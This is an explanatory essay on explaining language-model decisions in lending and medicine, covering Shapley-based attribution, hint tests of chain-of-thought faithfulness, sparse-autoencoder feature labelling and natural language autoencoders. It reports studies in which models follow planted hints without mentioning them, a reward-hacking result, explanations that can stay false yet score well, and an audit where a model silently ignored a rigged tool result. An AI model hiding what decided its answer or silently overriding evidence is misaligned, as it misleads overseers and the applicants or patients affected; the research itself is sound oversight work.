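Most methods treat a word as absent by replacing it with a neutral marker, or mask, and then measure the effect on the model's output. For a recommendation, the measure can be the log-odds of refusal. For a longer written answer, it is usually the probability of the original answer when the model reads the masked text.

With 4,000 tokens, the number of coalitions has 1,205 digits. Sampling 100 coalitions per token, roughly what Fumagalli and colleagues allowed per variable, would take 400,000 model runs. If the model takes a second to read the file, the runs for one applicant would take 4.6 days.

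The simplest remedy is to score larger pieces. Ten sections have only 1,024 coalitions, so the lender can compute their exact Shapley values in 17 minutes. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier methods that score paragraphs first, then sentences or words. If the officer's notes score highest and contain ten paragraphs, the lender can score those with another 1,024 runs, keeping the rest of the file visible. But a paragraph may contain several facts, and its score doesn't show which one mattered.

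Sections of the input can also repeat each other. If the form and the employer's letter both state a low income, hiding either one may not change the answer, because the figure is still in the other. A test that hides one section at a time would then wrongly suggest that income was irrelevant. Shapley values handle this because some coalitions leave out both sections.

A lender that holds the model's weights can use gradients instead. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and one forward and one backward pass show how sensitive the output is to every token's embedding. Integrated gradients, mentioned earlier for physical models, adds up these sensitivities along a path from a neutral text to the real one:

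$$\phi_i=(e_i-e'_i)\cdot\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}\bigl(e'+\alpha(e-e')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

Here *e* stands for the file's embeddings, *e′* for those of the neutral text and *f* for the output. The scores add up to the difference in output between the two texts. With 50 points on the path, the calculation takes about two and a half minutes if a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one. The points on the path are blends of embeddings that match no real words, much like the impossible applicants that KernelSHAP creates. Another gradient-style method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the output among the units of each layer, working back to the tokens in a single pass. A lender that rents its model and sees only the answers can use neither method.

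### Words that work together

Scores for single words mislead when the meaning depends on a combination of words. Kang and colleagues use the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where single-word methods give "never" and "fails" separate credit for making the review positive. Similarly, a loan file might say that the applicant "has never failed to make a payment". Suppose the log-odds of approval depend as follows on whether "never" and "failed" are visible.

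| Visible words | Model's output | Sum of Shapley values | With a joint term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "never" | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| "failed" | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each word has a Shapley value of 1, although either word alone lowers the output. The last column gives each word −1 and adds 4 when both are visible, which reproduces the model exactly. Researchers measure this kind of faithfulness by how well an explanation *f̂* predicts the output *f* across all the masks:

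$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S\bigl(\hat f(S)-f(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_S\bigl(f(S)-\bar f\bigr)^2}$$

The Shapley values have an R² of −0.33, which is worse than always predicting the average output, *f̄*. The best explanation without a joint term has an R² of only 0.33.

With 200 sentences there are 2.5 billion possible groups of five, too many to test one by one. SPEX assumes that only a few groups matter and that most of them are small. It uses methods from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. SPEX chooses masks so that each important group changes the outputs in its own pattern, then decodes the patterns to find the groups. On long texts, it reproduced the model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than single-input scores did. In one text of 128 sentences, the top group of three matched the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for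 the answer.

SPEX can also reveal a bad reason for an answer. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no need to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors mainly to the two mentions of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful combination of both mentions with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

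*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs. The number of runs grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs, so our 200 sentences would take about 23,000. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs to be equally faithful. Like OddSHAP, it finds the important groups by fitting gradient-boosted trees to the outputs of masked runs. This works because important large groups usually contain important smaller ones, a pattern that trees learn easily. In tests with up to 512 inputs, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear regression on single inputs.

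| Method | What it scores | Model runs | Time at a second per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 4,000 tokens | 400,000 | 4.6 days |
| SPEX | 200 sentences and their groups | 23,000 | 6.4 hours |
| ProxySPEX | 200 sentences and their groups | 3,100 to 12,200 | 51 minutes to 3.4 hours |
| Exact Shapley values in two stages | 10 sections, then 10 paragraphs | 2,048 | 34 minutes |
| Integrated gradients | 4,000 tokens | 50, forward and backward | 2.5 minutes |

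The ProxySPEX row uses the range of sample sizes that Butler and colleagues tested. The trees can miss important groups that don't contain smaller important groups. The explanations are also long, at about 200 terms each, so they suit a validator better than an applicant.

For a million refusals a month, the two-stage method would need about 790 copies of the model running continuously, while reading each file once would take less than half of one copy's time.

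### Planting a hint

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This explanation comes at no extra cost, but it may leave out whatever actually decided the answer. To test for that, researchers plant a hint:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as a remark in the loan file that a senior colleague would refuse this one.
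3. Keep the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted one.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

If the recommendation switches from approval to refusal but the reasoning mentions only the applicant's debts, the reasoning omits the factor that changed the outcome.

Critics of stated reasoning often quote two results from such tests. The first is that only 1 of 426 explanations mentioned the bias behind the answer. It comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), which tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now very old models.

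The second, a rate of under 2%, comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by Chen, Benton and colleagues. It applies to reward hacking, in which a model learns during training to exploit a shortcut that earns a high score. Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me* that the study's ordinary hint test gave higher rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 general-knowledge and science questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint 70% of the time. The rate ranged from 40% to 90% across models and did not reliably rise with model size. It was 79% for hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key and 36% for hints presented as the model's own earlier answer.

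These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests that more explicit hints and a broader definition of a mention may partly explain the increase. Classifying the same 10,276 cases differently raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%.

In a rougher keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A loan officer who sees only the final answer would miss most of these mentions, so a lender should store the full reasoning if its supplier provides it.

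### Medical questions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. When the prompt included a hint naming a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases, which would have given a clinician reading the explanation a chance to notice the problem, but it still followed wrong hints 80% of the time.

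The hint was very blunt, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat it as reliable information. A subtler bias, always putting the correct option second in the worked examples, had almost no effect on these models. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that a bias of this kind influenced the answers.

Another way to test reasoning is to remove the evidence it cites. Afolabi and colleagues removed the part of the question that each reasoning step cited, one step at a time, and only about 10% of removals changed the answer. Removals also corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, which the team took as a likely sign of unfaithful reasoning. But ChatGPT initially got only eight questions wrong, so its correction rate is very uncertain.

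Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models on 150 questions. Each model named five clinical concepts as the basis for its answer, and the team removed them from the question one by one. Only 23% of the removals changed the answer. The rate was lower for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%). Bolla and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

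I don't think the test can show that.

A well-supported answer should stay the same when one piece of evidence is removed. Suppose five findings each add 1 to the log-odds of a diagnosis over its nearest rival. Removing any one reduces the lead from 5 to 4 and doesn't change the answer, so the explanation scores zero even though the model used all five findings. Correct answers probably have more support on average, which would lower their explanations' scores.

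Random variation can push scores in the other direction. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, two runs on the same question disagree 48% of the time, so removing an irrelevant concept would often seem to change the answer. This may partly explain why Bolla and colleagues found higher scores for models and questions with less consistent answers. Their finding about agreement between models doesn't have this problem. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 9% on average. A hospital therefore can't treat a second model's agreement as confirmation of the first model's reasons.

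All these questions are multiple-choice. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, an October 2026 review, recommends extending removal tests to free-text diagnoses, which would be closer to how a clinician uses a long patient note.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

A chain of thought can leave out a hint and still describe part of the model's computation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. In their test on three small models, at least 80% of the explanations failed because they never mentioned the hint. Replacing the reasoning in these failed cases with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, so the reasoning had affected those answers.

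They also generated many explanations for each question. When a hint was attributed to a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. Generating more explanations made little difference for hints hidden in formatting or metadata.

The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in *k* attempts is

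$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With 16 attempts, this reaches 90% when *p* is only 13%. But an applicant receives only one explanation. If a colleague's remark turned an approval into a refusal, an explanation that omits the remark leaves out a principal reason. A lender therefore gets little legal protection from arguing that the explanation was incomplete rather than unfaithful.

Tests on financial data are also discouraging. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) asked language models whether each input variable raised or lowered their predictions, on datasets that included loans and bankruptcies. The models' answers matched SHAP's direction only slightly more than half the time, about as often as guessing would. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* treats such explanations as unverified and checks them against SHAP on 250 cases per dataset, because every model run is expensive. A lender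 could monitor its model with a similar sample, but the sample would not show whether the model's stated reasons for a particular applicant were accurate.

### The argument that language models cannot comply

Guo, Wu and Yiu, in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argue that financial firms cannot meet their duty to explain if they use language models. Their case has four premises:

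1. Six regulatory frameworks require explanations. They come from the EU, the US, the UK, Singapore, Hong Kong and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks.
2. Exact SHAP is infeasible because the number of coalitions doubles with every token.
3. LIME is unstable and can rank the same inputs differently on each run.
4. Chain-of-thought explanations are unfaithful, as the figures of 1 in 426 and under 2% show.

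They conclude that firms' compliance is only superficial and the field needs either major advances in interpretability or limits on where firms use these models.

The legal premise is too broad, because the BIS does not regulate individual lenders and the American guidance on model risk excludes generative AI. Regulation B still applies, but it requires lenders to give a few accurate reasons, not a score for every token.

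The premise about SHAP is true of exact scores for tokens, but a lender can compute exact scores for ten sections or estimate scores for sentences. Estimates can even come with a guarantee. Li, Zhao and Huai (2026), in *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models*, use sampled Shapley values to find influential training examples and then the important steps within them. For scores based on values between 0 and 1, their error bound after *M* random orderings of *n* items is

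$$b=2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2n/\delta)}{2M}}$$

where *δ* is the accepted chance that any score misses by more than *b*. Applied to the probability of refusal and our 200 sentences, a 95% guarantee that every score is within 0.1 would take about 1,800 orderings, or 360,000 model runs. That is possible but very expensive. The bound assumes the worst case, so typical errors should be smaller.

LIME's instability is a good reason to avoid LIME, but exact scores for sections don't vary this way if the model's outputs are repeatable. The premise about chains of thought is the strongest. Both quoted figures are worse than most of Young's results, but even the best of those 12 models failed to mention the hint in a tenth of cases, so a lender can't rely on stated reasoning alone.

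The paper therefore shows that several common methods are inadequate, but not that compliance is impossible. The harder problem for a lender is turning a passage into a reason. The lender has to name a factor, such as income or length of employment, rather than tell an applicant that the fourth section of the file counted against them. It also has to check that this factor affected the decision.

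The lender can check by raising the applicant's income wherever it appears in the file, leaving everything else unchanged and running the model again. If the applicant earns $40,000 and the model would approve them at $72,000, the lender can repeatedly halve the range to find the income at which the decision changes, to within $1,000, in five runs, provided that a higher income never counts against the applicant. The EU's Court of Justice has suggested that this kind of information might suffice. These runs don't rank income against the other factors, so an American lender would still need to compare several such edits before choosing the principal reasons.

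Guo and colleagues also consider hybrid systems as a counterargument. In one version, the language model only extracts facts from the file, such as income and missed payments, and a scorecard makes the decision. The scorecard provides exact reasons with almost no extra work, and a loan officer can check each extracted fact against the page it came from. However, the decision cannot take into account anything in the file that the scorecard has no column for.

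## Labelling a model's internal features automatically

A language model's stated reasoning may leave out the factor that decided its answer, but that factor had to pass through the network's activations. A lender that holds the model's weights can look for it there. The lender has to break the activations into parts that match recognisable concepts, then name each part. A large model may have a million of these parts, too many for people to name by hand.

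### Why single neurons are hard to read

Labelling individual neurons, the single units in a network's layers, usually fails because each neuron responds to unrelated things. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) explain why in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern of values across many neurons, called a direction, and each neuron takes part in many of these patterns.

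Suppose a layer has only two neurons and has to represent three facts about a borrower.

| Fact | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1 | 0 |
| Low income | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Short employment | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A value of −0.5 on the first neuron could mean low income or short employment, and nobody can tell which without looking at the second neuron.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

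A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the activation *h* as a longer list *z*, with one entry for each internal feature, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z=f(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first formula is the encoder. In the simplest version, *f* changes negative entries to zero. The second is the decoder, and each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one internal feature. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

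$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_h\bigl[\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1\bigr]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term, *λ* times the sum of the entries of *z*, is a penalty that pushes the autoencoder to use few internal features at once. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest entries of *z*.

In the example, the encoder can use the three rows of the table as its weights. Late payments with a strength of 2 produce the activation (2, 0). The encoder computes 2, −1 and −1 and changes the negatives to zero, which leaves only late payments. The decoder then rebuilds (2, 0) exactly. If low income is also present at the same strength, the activation is (1, 1.73), and the encoder detects both facts but outputs half their strength. If all three facts are present at equal strength, they cancel out and the encoder detects nothing. The method therefore works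 only when few concepts are active at a time.

### From activations to labels

A model's internal features come without labels. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced a way to generate them with another language model. GPT-4 read texts that strongly activated a neuron and proposed a label. Then, using only the label, it predicted the neuron's activation at every token of some test texts. In this method, which researchers call simulation, the label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, just over 1,000 (about one in 300) had labels that scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same labels and found high error rates even among those with the highest confidence.

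In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to sparse autoencoders with up to 262,000 features, of which usually fewer than 60 are active on any token. Their pipeline has four steps.

1. Run the model and the autoencoder over ten million tokens of web text, and record where each internal feature is active.
2. For each internal feature, pick 40 snippets of 32 tokens and mark the active tokens.
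3. Show the snippets to a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, and ask for a short label.
4. Give the label and some new snippets to a language model, and score how well it can tell where the internal feature is active.

The pipeline needs only one pass over the text to collect examples for all internal features, but rare features may never activate on that text. In a dictionary of 131,000 internal features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% never activated. This fell to 1% with text closer to the training data of the autoencoder that learned the features. A hospital that wants labels for a medical model should therefore run the pipeline on clinical text.

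### Detection, fuzzing and intervention

Paulo and colleagues wanted scoring methods that needed less compute than simulation. In detection, the scoring model reads whole snippets and uses the label to decide which ones activate the internal feature, which tests whether the label describes the right contexts. In fuzzing, it reads snippets with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature, which tests whether the label describes the right words.

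A label can score well on fuzzing and poorly on detection. One label, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing. The scoring model could confirm that a marked "is" fitted the label, but almost every sentence contains such a verb, so it couldn't pick out the sentences that activated the feature. When people rated 81 labels, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

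Neither score shows that an internal feature affects the output. One that responds to late payments throughout a loan file might have no influence on the recommendation. Intervention scoring tests for influence by raising the internal feature's activation while the model writes, and then asking how much more probable the label seems to a scoring model that reads the result:

$$S=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(\text{label}\mid\text{altered text})\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(\text{label}\mid\text{ordinary text})\bigr]$$

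If the label has a probability of 2% after ordinary text and 8% after altered text, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39. Pushing a feature strongly enough can make the model produce the same words every time, which are easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only when the pushes are equally strong, measured by how far each one shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

This method found an internal feature that makes the model write words about reputation. The feature's detection score was only 0.6, because the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. More generally, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some features that look meaningless from the texts that activate them can be understood from their effects on what the model writes.

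The table shows median scores from the main experiments, where 0.5 is the score for guessing.

| Source of the labelled units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Any, with labels assigned at random | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Autoencoder with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 32 most active neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 internal features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 internal features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
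| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 internal features | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Autoencoder features clearly score higher than neurons, and larger dictionaries score higher than smaller ones. On the Gemma dictionary of 131,000 features, human labels scored 0.75 and 0.74, about the same as Llama's labels, so a better labelling model may not help much.

A detection score of 0.74 is still low for explaining decisions. If the errors are evenly spread, the label fits about three in four of the texts that activate its feature. A lender that used such labels to explain its decisions would give a wrong reason about a quarter of the time.

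Searching by label works far worse. Most internal features are active in under 0.1% of texts. If a feature is active in 1,000 of a million texts, the label would fit 740 of them, but it would also fit 26% of the other 999,000. A validator looking for relevant files would therefore get about 350 false matches for each true one.

### What a million labels cost

The next table applies Paulo and colleagues' token counts, which assume 100 test snippets per score, to a dictionary of one million internal features. The prices come from *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), which lists gpt-5.4-nano at $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.80 per million output tokens, and gpt-5.4 at $10 and $40. Each label takes 1,280 input tokens for the 40 snippets, and we assume another 720 for instructions and 50 output tokens for the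 answer.

| Step | Tokens in | Tokens out | gpt-5.4-nano | gpt-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the label | 2,000 | 50 | $440 | $22,000 |
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $3,600 | $180,000 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $4,100 | $206,000 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $21,000 | $1.0 million |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $137,000 | $6.8 million |

With the cheap model, labelling the whole dictionary and scoring the labels by detection and fuzzing costs a little over $8,000, nearly all of it for scoring. A lender could instead score a random 1% of the labels for about $77, which would show how good the dictionary is on average but not which labels are wrong. The cheaper form of simulation needs token probabilities that suppliers of the leading closed models don't provide, so anyone using those models must pay for the token-by-token form.

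The lender labels a dictionary's features only once, but it has to run the encoder for every decision. Gemma 2 2B, a model with roughly two billion weights, has activations of 2,304 numbers. Comparing one activation with a million features takes 2.3 billion multiplications, about as many as the model needs to process a token. A dictionary of 74,000 features would increase the computation by less than a tenth, so a busy service has good reason to prefer a smaller dictionary.

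### How labels go wrong

Labels often go wrong because of the snippets in step 2. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest activations, one feature was labelled as responding to buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. The feature also responded to "buff" and to the television character Buffy, and the label's detection score was 0.74. Snippets from the whole range of activation strengths produced a label that covered these cases and scored 0.93. Similarly, a feature might respond most strongly to bankruptcies and more weakly to any late payment. The label "bankruptcy" would then be false for most of the borrowers it was applied to.

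Sampling the whole range can also make a label too broad. For another internal feature, the strongest snippets produced a label about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while snippets from the whole range produced a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. On average, though, sampling the whole range was slightly better.

Even an accurate label may not be specific. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that one label can describe many internal features, even if each represents a single clear concept. Detection rarely exposes this because it uses random texts for comparison. If an internal feature responds only to student loans, the label "loans" will pass easily, since few random texts mention loans of any kind.

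Some internal features may have no good label. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used a model's weights to find which tokens each feature promotes. In two Gemma 2 models, only about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent group, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". That share depends on cut-offs Liu and Deng chose, and a feature without such a group might still have another kind of label. But some of those features seem to affect which earlier words the model uses next, and ordinary language has no name for that effect.

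According to *DECODE* (2026), a low score could mean that the autoencoder found a poor internal feature or that the labelling model described a good one badly. The score doesn't show which. Different labelling models often produce contradictory labels for the same feature, and there is no correct answer to check them against.

### Agents that test rival labels

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built InterpAgent, a system of language-model agents that treats each label for an internal feature as a hypothesis. For each candidate label, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then runs them through the model. It ranks the candidates on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, and writes a new version based on where the best ones failed. If two quite different labels do equally well, it reports both. For one feature, it kept "Coding snippets and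 equations" alongside a label about medical research.

In another case, the original label was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. InterpAgent found that the texts were in informal French, which the label did not mention.

After four rounds of revision, each internal feature had one original label and four revised ones. If all five were equally good, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time. A revised label ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. With GPT-4o mini, the original ranked first for 37%, nearly twice the 20% expected by chance. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando call the Gemini and Claude results a consistent improvement, but these figures don't show that revision makes the average label better.

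The ranking is also noisy. In the French example, two revised labels had almost the same wording, but the texts written for one activated the internal feature much more than the comparison texts did, while those written for the other activated it less. More test texts would help, but they would add time and cost. InterpAgent already makes 13 calls to a language model per internal feature, which took three minutes and cost $0.006 with GPT-4o mini. Labelling a million features would cost about $6,100 and take over five years if InterpAgent handled them one at a time.

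A validator may not need a million labels, though. InterpAgent can also start from a topic and use a statistical test to find internal features that are more active on texts about that topic than on other texts. For Romance languages, it found 2,453 candidates, and a language model kept 18. A bank could search the same way for features that respond to a borrower's nationality and label only those.

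### Labels from the direction alone

An alternative is to skip the snippets and ask the model about the direction itself. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, gave a model a question like "What does X mean?" and replaced its activation at X with an internal feature's direction. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained models specifically for this task. They add the direction to the activations of a fixed prompt:

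$$h'=h+\alpha\,\bar n\,\hat v$$

Here *v̂* is the direction scaled to length 1, *n̄* is the average length of the prompt's activations, and *α* sets the strength, normally 0.2. Training adjusts only the layers after this point and teaches the model to write the label an existing database gives for that feature.

Once trained, the model can label a new internal feature from a short prompt, without searching through millions of tokens. The best version, which had 27 billion weights and was trained on 48,000 examples, agreed with the database on 52% of a general sample of new internal features. Without training, agreement was under 2%. The method also worked on a second dictionary for the same layer, with 64% agreement on a comparable sample, so a lender that replaces its autoencoder may not have to start again. Smaller models had much lower agreement, in some cases below 10%.

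These figures are hard to interpret. Meng and colleagues tested only internal features whose existing labels had passed a quality check, which leaves out the hardest cases. But some disagreements with the existing labels are not errors. The database described one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer produced "forever", the exact word that activated it most. The training labels also came from snippets, so the model may have learned the labels' mistakes. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* describes coherent labels from natural language autoencoders, which translate whole activations into text and probably never saw individual feature directions in training.

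### Do sparse autoencoders find a model's real units?

A good label is of little use if the internal feature is an accident of the autoencoder's training, and the loss can produce such features. Suppose late payments and debt-collection letters always appear together in loan files, each with a strength of 1, and their directions are at right angles. Two separate internal features incur a penalty of 2*λ*. A single feature along the diagonal, with a strength of √2, rebuilds the activation equally well with a penalty of 1.41*λ*, so merging the two concepts lowers the loss.

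Tests on artificial data, where researchers know the true directions, are discouraging. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders to study this kind of merging. None merged the concepts, but each failed to recover at least one. The autoencoders reconstructed their inputs nearly perfectly, even though the directions they learned were typically far from the true ones.

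*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading types of autoencoder on activations created from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common, even though they explained 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The facts an autoencoder misses in a lender's files are therefore likely to be the unusual ones.

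Korznikov and colleagues used a real language model to compare normal autoencoders with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting points. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on a test similar to detection, against 0.90 for the normal ones, and were about as good at changing specific facts in the model's answers. The researchers conclude that the usual tests cannot show whether an autoencoder has found meaningful internal features, but they do not reject autoencoders.

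The restriction required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. That still allowed a direction to turn by 37 degrees and reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real concept, far above the roughly 0.02 typical of two random directions in that model. With the directions fixed completely, the score for changing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. The autoencoder that Paulo and colleagues left entirely random also scored barely above guessing on detection. Training evidently does find something, but it may not be the units that the model itself uses.

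Autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts learn different internal features. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the features that don't recur individually still cover, as a group, the same regions of the activations. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) tries to make individual features recur more often. Until they recur reliably, a lender that retrains its autoencoder could get different reasons for an old decision even though the credit model has not changed.

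Other evidence favours autoencoders. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues found that classifiers built on internal features beat those built on raw activations or word counts in safety-critical tasks. Feldhus and Kopf cite a 2025 study with the opposite result, in which simple classifiers on the activations did better. Liu and Deng tested effects directly by switching off internal features that promote a coherent group of tokens. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, this changed the expected token's score more than switching off another internal feature of similar strength. These internal features influence the output, but many other directions might too, so the result doesn't prove that the autoencoder found the model's own units.

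A lender can use an internal feature without settling that question, provided it tests the feature's effect on the case. It can switch off the feature labelled "late payments", run the file again and see whether the recommendation changes. Testing the 20 most active features would take 20 extra runs, or about 20 seconds for the 4,000-token loan file described earlier. Two features can represent the same fact, so the lender would also have to switch off related ones together. The lender would still have to check the label against the file before giving it to the applicant as a reason.

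## Translating a model's activations into text

A natural language autoencoder describes a whole activation in a few sentences, rather than piece by piece through labels for internal features, and needs no dictionary of those features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the method. The team, which works at Anthropic, also released trained versions for several open models. Like a sparse autoencoder, the method needs access to the model's activations.

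### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation (a list of thousands of numbers) in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. For an activation from a loan file, the verbalizer might write that the text concerns an applicant with missed payments and that a refusal probably comes next.

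Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_h\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim V(h)}\bigl[\|h-R(t)\|^2\bigr],\qquad \text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here *h* is an activation scaled to length 1, *t* is the text that the verbalizer *V* writes about it, and *R* is the reconstructor. The second formula gives the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The FVE compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation *h̄*. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

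Untrained copies write nonsense because their earlier training never put an activation where a word should be. The team asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and describe what a model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. Training both copies on these descriptions, a step called the warm start, gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. In the main stage, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that lead to smaller errors more likely. This raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

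### Why the text can be false

The loss compares two lists of numbers and does not measure what the words between them mean. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proved that no reconstruction score can certify that a reader will understand the text correctly. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "income" for every activation about debt and "debt" for every activation about income. The reconstructor could learn to swap the words back, and the loss would be just as low. But a loan officer would read the wrong reason every time.

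The warm start and a penalty for drifting from its writing style both make such codes less likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. But descriptions in ordinary English can still be false. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B with a warm start of deliberately false statements. This version had an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal version, although only 0.7% of its claims fitted the text. For the normal version, only 7.6% of claims did, down from 21% before reinforcement learning.

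Training removes useless text. When Zhang and Turner ended every warm-start example with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. But a false statement can survive if it helps identify the activation. Much of the useful information seems to be in the last passage, which usually quotes the final word of the text. A version trained on that passage alone reached an FVE of 0.67.

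### Evidence from audits

Anthropic used the method to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that result.

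The team checked this with attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how internal features affect an answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and it influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. A hospital would want to catch the same fault in a model that ignored a laboratory result because the result conflicted with an earlier guess.

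The team also tested whether editing a description could change what the model did. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "rabbit". The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit, so the researchers changed it to a mouse and made matching changes to the other words. They rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference, Δ, to the real one:

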